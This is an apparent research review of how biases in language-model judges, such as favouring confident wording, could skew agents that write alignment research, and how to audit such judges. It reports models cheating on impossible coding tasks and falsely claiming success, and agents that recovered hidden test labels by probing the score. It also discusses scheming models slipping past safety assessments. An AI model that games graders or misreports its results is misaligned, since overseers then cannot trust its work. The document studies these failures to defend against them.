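Li and colleagues argue that training on grades that favor model-written sections would produce more of the same prose. They instead learned new rubrics from expert writing. A language model repeatedly revised the instructions for writing rubrics to make human-written sections outscore model-written ones by as much as possible. On held-out papers, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for the human sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for the model's. The new rubrics rewarded selection and economy more than coverage.

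The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B on these rubrics. After the first round, they learned a second set of rubrics from the faults that remained, trained the model again, and kept a third set for testing. On a scale where the human original scores 10, the model rose from 8.1 to 11.3 on the first set and from 8.4 to 9.6 on the third. The larger gain on the first set may mean some of the improvement was specific to the rubrics used in training. However, the score on the second set, which was also used in training, stayed at 10.4.

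People also preferred the trained model's sections to the untrained model's, by 16 to 2, in a blind comparison on the researchers' own papers. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the raters had developed the method and did not compare the trained model with human writers.

The method also assumes that the human version is better. That is reasonable for well-chosen papers, but a rubric that separates human from model text might reward signs of human authorship that have nothing to do with quality. The researchers told the revising model to avoid such signs. On a disputed question, if most of the chosen experts take one side, the rubrics could also end up counting that side's arguments as a mark of good writing.

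### Which biases have grown in training?

Researchers have seen some biases grow during training, but they have measured others only in fixed judges grading texts that do not change in response to the grades.

| Bias | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Self-praise, particular words, layout, phrases of blessing | Grew in six of eight runs after Wang and colleagues planted them |
| Credit for incomplete or loosely related content | Grew with an ordinary weak judge (Mahmoud and colleagues) |
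| Longer text | Grew in runs by Yue and Vance and by Kenton and colleagues |
| Doubt about a kind of question | Grew on short factual questions (Yue and Vance) |
| Invented authority | Appeared in training on general instructions (Liu and colleagues) |
| Confident over hedged wording | Fixed judges, apart from the authoritative language in one mathematics experiment |
| The judge's own output or model family | Fixed judges only |
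| Prestigious sources and claimed majorities | Fixed judges only |
| Model-written over human-written papers | Fixed judges only |
| One side of a disputed question | Fixed judges only, and not on AI risk |

Of the biases in the lower half of the table, self-preference is probably among the least likely to grow. It varies across judges. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) finds it positive in eight of 20 models, negative in nine and near zero in three. A bonus for authorship would also cancel out when the agent's own reports are compared with each other, because each report would get the same bonus.

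Reports vary in how confidently they are worded, and all six reviewers in the peer-review experiment preferred confident wording to heavy hedging. Of the biases that researchers have measured mainly in fixed judges, this preference therefore seems the most likely to grow in training. How much it grows would depend on whether the judge also detects when a hedge makes a report more accurate.

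## What would these biases teach an agent that writes about how hard alignment is?

Nobody appears to have published a training run in which a model judge graded an agent's reports on how hard alignment is, so predicting what such an agent would learn means combining results from other tasks. Each prediction holds only if judges favour some feature of a text, they still favour it in a report on alignment, and training makes the agent produce more of it.

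The table applies these steps to the example question of whether current alignment methods will work for much more capable systems. "Measured" means researchers have tested the step, though on other material. "Inferred" means related results make the step likely.

| Report that might gain | Do judges favour the feature? | Would they in a report on alignment? | Would an agent learn it? | Conclusion favoured |
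|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hedges | Measured | Inferred | Inferred | Neither |
| More prestigious sources | Measured for expert labels and notes, mixed for citations | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on the source |
| An estimate near the judge's own | Unknown | Unknown | Inferred, if judges favour it | Depends on the judge |
| Prose like the judge's own | Measured for some judges | Inferred | Unknown | Neither, as far as anyone knows |

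### Fewer hedges

The evidence is strongest that these biases would teach an agent to hedge less. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to confidently worded versions of both accepted and rejected papers, except that Gemini 3.5 Flash did not do so for rejected ones. Reviews of the confident versions were also more positive about methodology, theory and contribution, so a developer who read them might think the research itself had earned the higher score.

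*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider set of changes. Two models rewrote 120 conference papers in opposite directions along six features, and five model reviewers scored the results. On average, versions with assertive claims scored 0.54 points higher than versions with cautious ones. Versions with broadly framed findings scored 0.43 points higher than versions that limited the findings to the settings tested. The difference between sophisticated and simple language was only 0.01 points.

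The result on scope is especially relevant to alignment, where a careful report says that its experiment covered a few current models and that stronger ones may behave differently. If judges penalise reports for stating these limits, an agent would get more reward for writing "this method fails on language models" than "this method failed on the three models tested".

That is an inference from papers in which authors described their own results. The rewriting models could also change tables, captions and emphasis, so the scores may reflect those changes as well as the strength of the claims.

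A report could also conclude that the evidence doesn't settle the question. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four judges 150 claims whose evidence had been labelled as conflicting in a fact-checking dataset. The judges could answer "conflicting", and their instructions included three examples of that answer. They still chose "supports" or "refutes" for 21% to 48% of the claims. When Xu separately asked two of the judges whether the evidence had two sides, they recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had picked a side.

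Xu acknowledges that the dataset's "conflicting" labels may not be reliable. Nobody seems to have tested whether a judge that picks a side also marks down a report that declines to.

### Sources, estimates and style

Prestigious sources support both sides of this dispute. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists senior researchers' high estimates of extinction risk. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the risk above 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, put it at about 50% without giving a time frame. But Anthropic published Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), whose title would suit an optimistic report. An agent that learned to cite Anthropic could therefore argue for either side.

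It is unclear whether an agent would learn to cite famous names, because nobody has isolated the effect of a real source's prestige on a grade.

An agent might also learn to give the judge's own estimate. Models' estimates of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment are near 10%, but no experiment shows that a report scores higher for giving a similar figure. Even if it does, agents could converge on that figure and still write alarming or reassuring reports, because "there is a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe" and "catastrophe is unlikely" are both consistent with it.

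The judge's preference for its own style could make reports sound alike if the judge rewards familiar phrasing from any author, not just text it wrote itself. There is no evidence that this would favour a particular conclusion about alignment.

### Overconfidence in either direction

A made-up judge shows why these biases could produce overconfidence without pushing towards optimism. Suppose that it gives every report 6 points for quality, adds 0.4 for confident wording and adds 0.1 for a pessimistic conclusion:

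| | Hedged | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| Current methods will fail | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| Current methods will work | 6.0 | 6.4 |

The confident optimistic report scores higher than the hedged pessimistic one, so the agent gains more by dropping its hedges than by changing sides. If it starts out writing mostly pessimistic reports, it will probably become a confident pessimist. If the judge instead adds the 0.1 for optimism, and the agent starts out optimistic, the same process produces a confident optimist.

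The prediction that the agent would become overconfident is therefore better supported than a prediction that it would favor either conclusion about how hard alignment is. It still depends on how the agent writes before training, because an agent that already hedges sparingly would have few hedges to remove.

An agent's reports could also plausibly become uniform, because a judge's slight doubt about one side could spread across them, as doubts about one kind of question did in Yue and Vance's experiments. Agents can converge for other reasons too. When Chen and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to make a model less sycophantic, 98% of the proposed methods used the same basic technique, which the researchers attribute to its dominance in the literature.

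### How a convincing safety assessment could be wrong

Bowkis and colleagues describe a scenario in which a developer relies on such agents, and each generation helps to study the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps to assess its successor.

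They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming and do not sabotage it. The assessment can still be wrong because graders reward work that looks right to them. An invented example shows how this concentrates errors where reviewers miss them. Of 100 reports, 10 contain an obvious error and 10 others contain a subtle one. A grader rejects nine of the reports with obvious errors but only two of those with subtle errors:

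| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before grading | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| After grading | 1 | 8 | 89 |

The accepted reports are better on average, since the share with errors falls from 20% to about 10%. But eight of the nine remaining errors are subtle. An agent trained on these grades learns to avoid obvious errors but gets little help with subtle ones. If a subtle error makes a report more persuasive, training can make that error more common.

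An assessment can also fail when every paper in it is sound on its own terms. Suppose that the developer starts with a 50% probability that the next model is scheming, and that ten papers each report a reassuring test. A sound test reassures 80% of the time if the model is not scheming and 40% of the time if it is. If the papers are independent, the odds of scheming fall to

(0.4 / 0.8)^10 = 1 in 1,024

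or a probability of about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten papers rest on the same false assumption, in which case the tests reassure 80% of the time whether or not the model is scheming. The odds are then

0.9 × (0.4 / 0.8)^10 + 0.1 = 0.101

which is a probability of 9.2%, more than 90 times higher. Ten more papers with the same assumption would lower it only to 9.1%.

Only some parts of the argument depend on biased graders:

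| Claim by Bowkis and colleagues | Does it need flawed or biased grading? |
|---|---|
| Developers cannot safely learn from a catastrophic mistake | No |
| Training leaves the errors that graders miss | Yes, though a blind spot is enough |
| Agents make mistakes that people do not expect | No |
| Agents' errors are correlated | Partly: a shared reward model is one cause, and shared weights, data and methods are others |
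| A large volume of research hides these correlations | No |
| Agents may use arguments that people cannot follow | No |

A judge that prefers confident wording could worsen the problem by rewarding papers that don't mention a doubtful assumption they share. A judge that favours one theory of how models work could also lead more papers to rely on that theory.

Biases that favour neither side can still do more harm in one direction than the other. A developer loses time and useful products when an assessment overstates risk, but may deploy a dangerous model when it understates risk. A developer that keeps commissioning research until an assessment suggests its model is safe would also act on optimistic errors and discard pessimistic ones.

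Bowkis and colleagues make a conceptual argument without running an experiment. They point out that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported success on 29%. Those figures show that models produce misleading work when a task is too hard, but people can still catch many of these errors. The false credit in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs is closer to the proposed mechanism, but it was much rarer with their stronger judge, so the size of the problem depends on the grader.

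### Research that experiments can check

Some kinds of alignment research are more exposed to this problem than others. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes kinds of research by how people evaluate them.

Some projects aim to improve a number, such as how often a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. Others resemble ordinary empirical science, where researchers must interpret their experiments but can test the interpretation with further predictions and experiments. Conceptual research can't be checked this way when people need to evaluate it, so they can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith's examples of conceptual research include threat models, overall strategies and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough).

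A grader can check the example report's account of experiments on current models, and other researchers can repeat those experiments. Extending the results to much more capable systems is largely conceptual work, and the LMCA and TASTE results suggest that judges are still less reliable than experts at this kind of work.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research, because people have a good record of evaluating similar work in physics and biology. Automated researchers could then run many experiments on oversight methods and how models generalise, which would make conceptual work easier to evaluate. Carlsmith also expects developers can build a safe AI researcher of top human ability without major conceptual advances, though a convincing case that it is safe would still be partly conceptual.

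The boundary is less clear than this plan suggests. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* objects that empirical work depends on conceptual work, because researchers may not be measuring what they think they are. For example, researchers might conclude that a model has become more honest when the model has only learned to recognise honesty tests. More data from the same tests would not reveal the mistake.

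### Training agents beyond what graders can check

Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, two long-standing writers on alignment, raised an earlier version of this worry when they argued that people who cannot solve a problem will train an AI to repeat their own bad ideas about it. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, AI safety researcher Clymer (2025) replies that graders don't need to know the right answer if they can recognise good ways of looking for it.

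Under this proposal, developers grade how well agents respond to evidence and identify important uncertainties. They choose questions on which graders have few preconceptions, such as how student-loan policy affects university enrolment, and avoid questions such as whether to legalise guns. They train several agents under slightly different conditions and have them research and debate important decisions, including whether to deploy a model. To check the method, developers could hide all data from after 2020 and see whether the agents forecast later events or rediscover later results.

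Choosing unfamiliar topics should reduce the effect of a judge's own views. It would do less to reduce the effect of a preference for confident wording, which could appear on any topic. An agent might learn to stop hedging in reports on student loans and then do the same when writing about alignment, just as the models in Yue and Vance's experiments carried over their preference for longer answers. Training several agents would not help much if the same judge graded them all.

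The forecasting test is a stronger part of the proposal because it exposes confident claims that turn out wrong. But it only covers questions whose answers people eventually learn. Good forecasts about existing models would be encouraging, but they could not show that the agents are right about much more capable models.

Clymer accepts that the plan fails if agents care more about approval than truth, or if they fake good behaviour during training. One commenter adds that the danger is work that looks good but has subtle flaws. Clymer answers that agents can learn to find such flaws to the extent that people can identify them, which leaves out flaws that graders consistently miss.

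### Human reviewers have biases too

People also respond to how research is written. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated identical scientific content lower when the English looked non-native, though the evidence was preliminary and covered only abstracts. In another study, a simulated peer review, writing style was modestly associated with recommendations to publish. Macharla Vasu and colleagues' own experiment cannot show whether people share the judges' preference for confident wording, because human reviewers scored only the original papers.

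Replacing model judges with people would therefore not guarantee neutral grades. Bowkis and colleagues accept this and expect agents trained on human feedback to learn from the mistakes in that feedback too. Peer review is still an imperfect comparison, because a human author may meet a few reviewers a year, who often disagree, while an agent may receive thousands of grades from one judge and adjust to each.

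Clymer sets a more modest standard, which is that agents reach better conclusions than people would without them. A biased agent could meet this standard, but to confirm that it had, a developer would need a way to compare its conclusions with those people's, which is hardest on questions that experts dispute.

### Would stronger judges solve the problem?

There is some evidence that stronger judges would help. Li and colleagues used two judges from the same developer, GPT-5 mini and the stronger GPT-5.5. Averaged over both rewriting models and both sets of review instructions, the gap between assertive and cautious claims was 0.79 points with GPT-5 mini and 0.17 with GPT-5.5. That is a large reduction, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

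Other biases may not shrink as models get larger. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a legal benchmark on which larger models appeared more likely to trust authoritative but false sources. It also mentions a case where judges often ignored a wrong reference answer, so deference varies with the task.

In Kauk's survey, newer models gave higher upper bounds for the risk, which suggests that they express more uncertainty. But their best estimates were closer together, so newer judges might accept wider ranges and still push agents towards the same central number.

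Agents will improve as well, so a judge that catches today's subtle errors may miss those in a stronger agent's work. Without an answer key, the people checking a new judge also can't easily tell whether it has lost a bias or shares it with them.

### Alignment research with measurable outcomes

For many alignment problems, an experiment can supply a large part of the grade. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had nine Claude agents try to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A method's score was the share it recovered of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days. Confident prose did not raise the agents' score, because it was calculated using the correct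 labels.

Chen and colleagues extended this approach to ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Their agents repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it to a small model and checked the result on several benchmarks. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven failures for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

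These experiments are good evidence that agents can make real progress on alignment without a judge that rewards persuasive reports. They also limit the scope of the argument by Bowkis and colleagues, which concerns tasks that are hard to supervise. A developer could use agents for work with measurable results long before trusting them with a full safety assessment.

Agents can exploit the grader even when outcomes are measurable. In Wen and colleagues' study, agents worked out hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. None of the researchers had predicted the exploits they found. When they tried one of the leading methods on a production-scale model, the gain was only 0.5 points, which could have been chance.

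Some of the measurements also rely on model judges, which Chen and colleagues used to score some benchmarks and to audit behaviour in longer conversations. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that raised its score on such an audit to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. Sonnet 5 optimised the audit score directly, so this result is weaker evidence than the tests on unseen benchmarks.

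Chen and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. An agent could report the benchmark gains accurately and still overstate what they imply for much more capable systems. Benchmark scores would not reveal that mistake, so a judge grading the report would have to catch it.

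## Which remedies work, and how can a judge be tested?

Developers can hide a cue from the judge, tell the judge to ignore it, train the judge against it, correct the grades afterwards, let the judge gather its own evidence, or use a panel. Most of these remedies have reduced some bias, but nearly always on questions with known answers. Several can also make the judge worse at recognising real differences in quality. Nobody appears to have tested any of them on reports about contested claims.

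### Hiding names

Removing author details fully removes a judge's bias towards famous universities, because the judge never sees the university's name. It does little to reduce family preference, because judges seem to respond to the text itself. Rewriting all the reports in one style would probably reduce it more, since self-preference fell when Chen, Wang and colleagues did this with pairs of answers. But the rewriting model might drop a qualifier, which would change what the report says about a contested claim.

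Hiding the names of sources removes information. If a company's name is replaced with "a laboratory", the judge can't tell that the company was testing its own product. It would be better to replace the name with the relevant fact, such as "the company that built the model".

### Telling the judge to ignore a cue

The cheapest remedy is a line in the judge's instructions. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tried it against a preference for answers that display their sources. They took answers that already contained their evidence and added source titles, citation marks and similar labels, but no new facts. The judges could call a tie, which was the right verdict. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 instead chose the labelled answer 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. (The 2026 judges that distrusted citations in the rerun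 of CALM were reading invented ones.)

The researchers then tested five sets of instructions, ranging from no warning to a rule that required ties. Stronger wording removed the preference. In a test where the labelled answer was slightly worse, GPT-5.5 chose it 50.5% of the time without a warning and never under the stricter instructions.

The drawback appeared in 100 pairs where both answers were correct but the labelled one left out or weakened a step in the evidence. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of these pairs. When told to put correctness first, Claude chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek 79.0%, and both called the remaining pairs ties. Under the strictest instructions, which the researchers meant as a stress test, none of the three judges chose it more than 15% of the time. Yet accuracy on pairs with one right and one wrong answer stayed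 at 93% or more, so testing only on such pairs would have missed the problem. This matters for contested claims because two good reports are more likely to differ by a missing step than by an obvious error.

Masking the sources avoided most of this loss. A model first summarised each answer, leaving out the citations but recording the evidence, the reasoning and anything missing. Each of the three judges then compared the summaries and chose the complete answer at least 97% of the time. This method cost five to six times as much as an ordinary comparison. The summarising model also does some of the grading, because deciding what is missing is a judgement about quality.

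Other simple remedies have a mixed record. *Judging the Judges* compares several strategies on five models. On general chat questions, it finds significant gains for only five combinations of model and strategy, the largest being 11.5 points. Showing the answers in both orders, a standard remedy for position bias, significantly worsened the performance of three of the judges on a set of deliberately misleading pairs. A developer also can't use a judge's explanations to confirm that an instruction worked, because they rarely mention the cues that influenced the verdict.

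### Training the judge

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* trains small judges to resist 12 known biases, including preferences for cited sources, assertive wording and majority opinion. The added training examples are mostly bad answers that contain errors and strongly display a feature linked to one of the biases. The test measures the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong when such a feature is added to the answer pair. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, this share was 20.7% after ordinary training and 10.8% after training with the biased examples.

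Some of this large reduction may be overcorrection. The trained judge was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the pairs altered to include a biased feature. A judge that ignored the feature should have scored about the same on both. The altered pairs were apparently not easier, because the ordinarily trained judge's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 64.9% on them. Assertive wording and citations marked the bad answers in the training data, so the trained judge may have learned to penalize them. Putting these features in good answers just as often would remove this shortcut.

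Adding more biased examples worsened the results. Accuracy on one general benchmark was 60.7% with one biased pair for every four ordinary ones, but 53.2% with equal numbers of each. With equal numbers, the share of overturned verdicts was 11.9%. The method also covers only biases that someone has listed, and it needs pairs with a known better answer.

Even a well-trained judge may not stay reliable once an agent trains on its grades. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment experiments, with Haiku 4.5 also acting as the judge. The stronger Claude Opus 4.5 stood in for a human expert. When the judge stayed fixed, the expert's scores for the plans rose at first and then fell within a few hundred training steps. When they regularly retrained the judge on fresh written feedback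 from the expert, the agent did as well as one trained directly on the expert's grades, while using a tenth as many of them.

This suggests that developers should keep collecting expert feedback throughout training. But Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 come from the same developer, and the experiment would not reveal a bias they share.

### Correcting the grades afterwards

An analyst can also try to estimate a judge's bias and subtract it. Leaving out the order of the reports, the usual model for comparing reports A and B is

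log-odds that A wins = (quality of A − quality of B) + c × (x of A − x of B)

where x is 1 if a report has some feature, such as confident wording, and 0 if it does not, and c is the judge's bias towards that feature.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that ordinary comparisons can never determine c. Suppose that confident reports tend to beat hedged ones by 0.4 on the log-odds scale. The judge may be adding 0.4 for confidence, or it may be unbiased and the confident reports better by 0.4. Both explanations predict the same results for every pair. In the researchers' tests, collecting 26 times as many comparisons added no information about c. The software still returns an estimate, but only because it assumes that the feature is unrelated to quality.

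When that assumption is true, the correction can work well. When five cheap judges looked for the best five of 30 answers, it raised the share they found by 20 to 32 percentage points. The strongest judges gained nothing, since they already found all five. But when longer summaries really were better, correcting for length lowered the share of the best ones found from 52% to 43%.

Using paired versions of the same content solves the problem if both versions are equally good, because the quality terms then cancel and only c remains. That assumption is safe when only the name of a source changes and the name adds nothing, but doubtful when a hedge changes the claim.

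### Judges that gather their own evidence

A judge with tools can open a cited paper, rerun an analysis or check what a survey found. This should help it catch false citations and false claims about expert opinion. But tools don't stop a judge from deferring to someone else's verdict, as the false expert note in the November 2026 study by Brown and colleagues showed.

In that study, investigating for longer did not reliably stop judges from abandoning correct verdicts. The two Claude judges abandoned them more often when they took more steps, while the two open-weight judges abandoned them less often. The Claude result could be due to difficult cases, which take longer to check and leave more room for doubt.

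The note had roughly half as much effect when the researchers placed it in the middle of the agent's work instead of in the judge's instructions. This is mildly reassuring for research reports, because an agent can usually control only its own text.

Brown and colleagues tested four remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The note always contradicted the verdict the judge had reached without it, so it was true only when that verdict was wrong.

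| Remedy | Correct verdicts the note overturned | Wrong verdicts the note corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Instruction not to defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Checklist that requires evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Advice distilled from the judge's past work | 8% | 13% |
| Second pass that audits "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% |

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, 2026) proposes that a judge settle its evidence before scoring or ranking anything. The checklist is similar, and it prevented few of the harmful reversals. This makes sense if the judge usually found the right evidence and then gave a verdict that contradicted it.

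The instruction worked best, but its value depends on the judge's accuracy. It keeps 13 of every 100 correct verdicts from being overturned, but also prevents 18 of every 100 wrong ones from being corrected. In this set-up, it therefore helps only if the judge would be right more than 58% of the time without the note. The best model on TASTE matched the researchers' preferences between proposals 60% of the time. If the same rates applied there, the instruction would make almost no difference to accuracy.

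### Panels of judges

Averaging several judges reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks, but judges often make the same mistakes. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested five open-weight models with two prompts each, which makes ten judges. On pairs with a known better answer, ρ was about 0.21:

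10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

A hundred such judges would be equivalent to 4.6 independent ones. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches a limit of 1/ρ, or about 4.8.

Other panels do no better. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels shopping data, reports 2.6 for 21 combinations of model and prompt. More accurate judges can be even less independent. In Hossain and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of one set of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

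But a panel's accuracy depends on more than how independent its judges are. A majority vote of those three judges was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of 11 judges that was equivalent to 3.8 independent ones.

Choosing judges from different developers sometimes helps. In *SynthAVE*, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. But Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges from different developers were about as correlated with each other as three Gemini models were.

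The formula describes errors that vary from one judge to another. A bias that all the judges share does not average out, however large the panel. In the peer-review experiment, the gap in win rate between the confident and hedged versions averaged about 27 points. It ranged from 9 for Gemini to 43 for Gemma, so no weighted average of the six judges could bring it below 9.

Agreement among judges can come from a shared bias. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes a pitch for a for-profit school-tutoring company in China, a kind of business the country had banned in 2021. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the pitch 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3, and both praised its professional presentation. When the judges had to set out relevant knowledge before grading, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7, but Gemini's score stayed at 9.9.

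The same procedure lowered agreement between judges overall, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that much of the earlier agreement was superficial. Agreement may also have fallen because each judge now wrote its own rubric, so the judges were grading different things. The separate rubrics did matter, since in the researchers' own tests, sharing only the rubric's category names restored 62% of the agreement.

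Some methods pull each judge towards the panel's consensus. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with ten judges and raised the average correlation with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. They warn that the method could reinforce a bias shared by most of the judges. On a contested claim, it would also penalise a judge for a defensible minority view.

### An audit for a judge of contested claims

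An audit should test the particular judge, with the rubric and instructions it will actually use. It could combine these tests:

| Test | What changes | What a fair judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The same finding appears under a famous name, an obscure name or a neutral description | Gives the same grade, if the name adds nothing |
| Expert opinion | The report claims a false consensus, describes the real split or mentions neither | Marks down the false claim |
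| Wording | The same probability and scope appear in blunt or cautious language | Gives the same grade |
| Conclusion | The report reaches the opposite conclusion from equally strong arguments | Gives the same grade on average |
| Author | Judges from several model families grade reports from all those families | Gives its own family no extra credit |
| Real flaw | The report leaves out a necessary step in its argument | Gives a lower grade |
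| Repetition | Nothing | Gives the same grade, apart from noise |

The test with a real flaw is included because of the ties in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. A judge that gave every report the same grade would pass nearly all the other tests.

Experts from both sides of the dispute should check all the rewrites, not only the reversed conclusions, without knowing which version is the original. The audit should also include both the question of whether current alignment methods will work and the question of whether they will fail, because a judge that tends to favour "no" could otherwise appear pessimistic about these methods.

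The author test needs at least three model families. With only two, the column-wise gap described earlier is the same for both judges, so it shows that they disagree but not which one is biased. *Skewed Score*, from the UK AI Security Institute, offers a way to analyse the whole audit at once by fitting a statistical model in which each score depends on properties of both the grader and the text, such as which model wrote it.

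Experts should also grade some of the reports blind, and the developer should keep every expert's grade and record that expert's own view of the dispute. If the judge agrees with optimistic experts on 70% of comparisons and with pessimistic ones on 50%, the average of 60% would not show this difference. An expert who disagrees with everyone else may have noticed something the others missed, so the developer should also keep the reasons for such grades.

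### How many pairs does an audit need?

In the peer-review experiment, GPT-5.5 scored the confident version higher for 20% of papers and the hedged version higher for 8%. The net difference is 0.12. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a split at the usual 5% significance level, an audit needs roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 + 0.08 − 0.12²) / 0.12² = 145 pairs

Detecting Gemini's split of 36% to 27% would take about 600 pairs, because the net difference is smaller and the verdicts go in both directions more often. An audit that tests five cues should use a stricter threshold to limit false alarms. A 1% threshold for each cue raises the 145 pairs to about 215.

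Each pair should come from a different report. Extra judges or repeated runs reduce noise, but they don't count as extra reports. In Hossain and colleagues' samples of 100 pairs graded by ten judges, a test that ignored this and treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

An audit that finds no significant bias is only weak evidence that the judge is unbiased. If each version wins 14% of 145 pairs and neither wins the rest, the 95% confidence interval includes a net preference of almost 9 percentage points in either direction. Training can exploit much smaller preferences when reports are otherwise about equal. A developer should therefore repeat the audit during training, using the agent's latest reports.

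### The cost of overcorrection

If a judge that penalises hedges were changed to reward them, an agent could score higher by writing "may" in every sentence, and readers could no longer tell its doubtful claims from its well-supported ones. If the judge rewarded dissent, the agent could learn to invent a minority view or to give a fringe position half the report. Teaching the judge to distrust citations might lead the agent to leave out useful sources.

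Rewarding calibrated probabilities would avoid paying for tone. An agent is calibrated if the things it calls 60% likely happen about 60% of the time. Suppose it states a probability q and pays a penalty of (q − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is p, then

average penalty = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest when q equals p. For an event that is 60% likely, an answer of 60% costs 0.24 on average, a timid 50% costs 0.25 and an overconfident 95% costs 0.36.

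This rule needs a known outcome, and a contested claim may not have one for years, if ever. Using the judge's own estimate instead would teach the agent to repeat that estimate. Developers could apply the rule to narrower questions that experiments will settle, such as whether a training method that works on one model will also work on the next. Developers would have to choose the questions, because an agent that chose its own could fill its reports with easy forecasts. Nobody knows whether good calibration on such questions would carry over to the larger dispute.

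The other option is to reward the quality of the arguments, as in LMCA's rubric, which grades a critique partly on how much of a position it refutes. A developer could combine this with the masking method by having a separate model turn each report into a list of claims, stated probabilities, evidence and inferences, and giving the judge only the list to grade. Confident prose and famous names would then not directly raise the grade. But the model that makes the list could leave out a qualifier, and the judge's own view could still affect how strong it finds each argument. The developer would need to run the test with reversed conclusions on this judge too.
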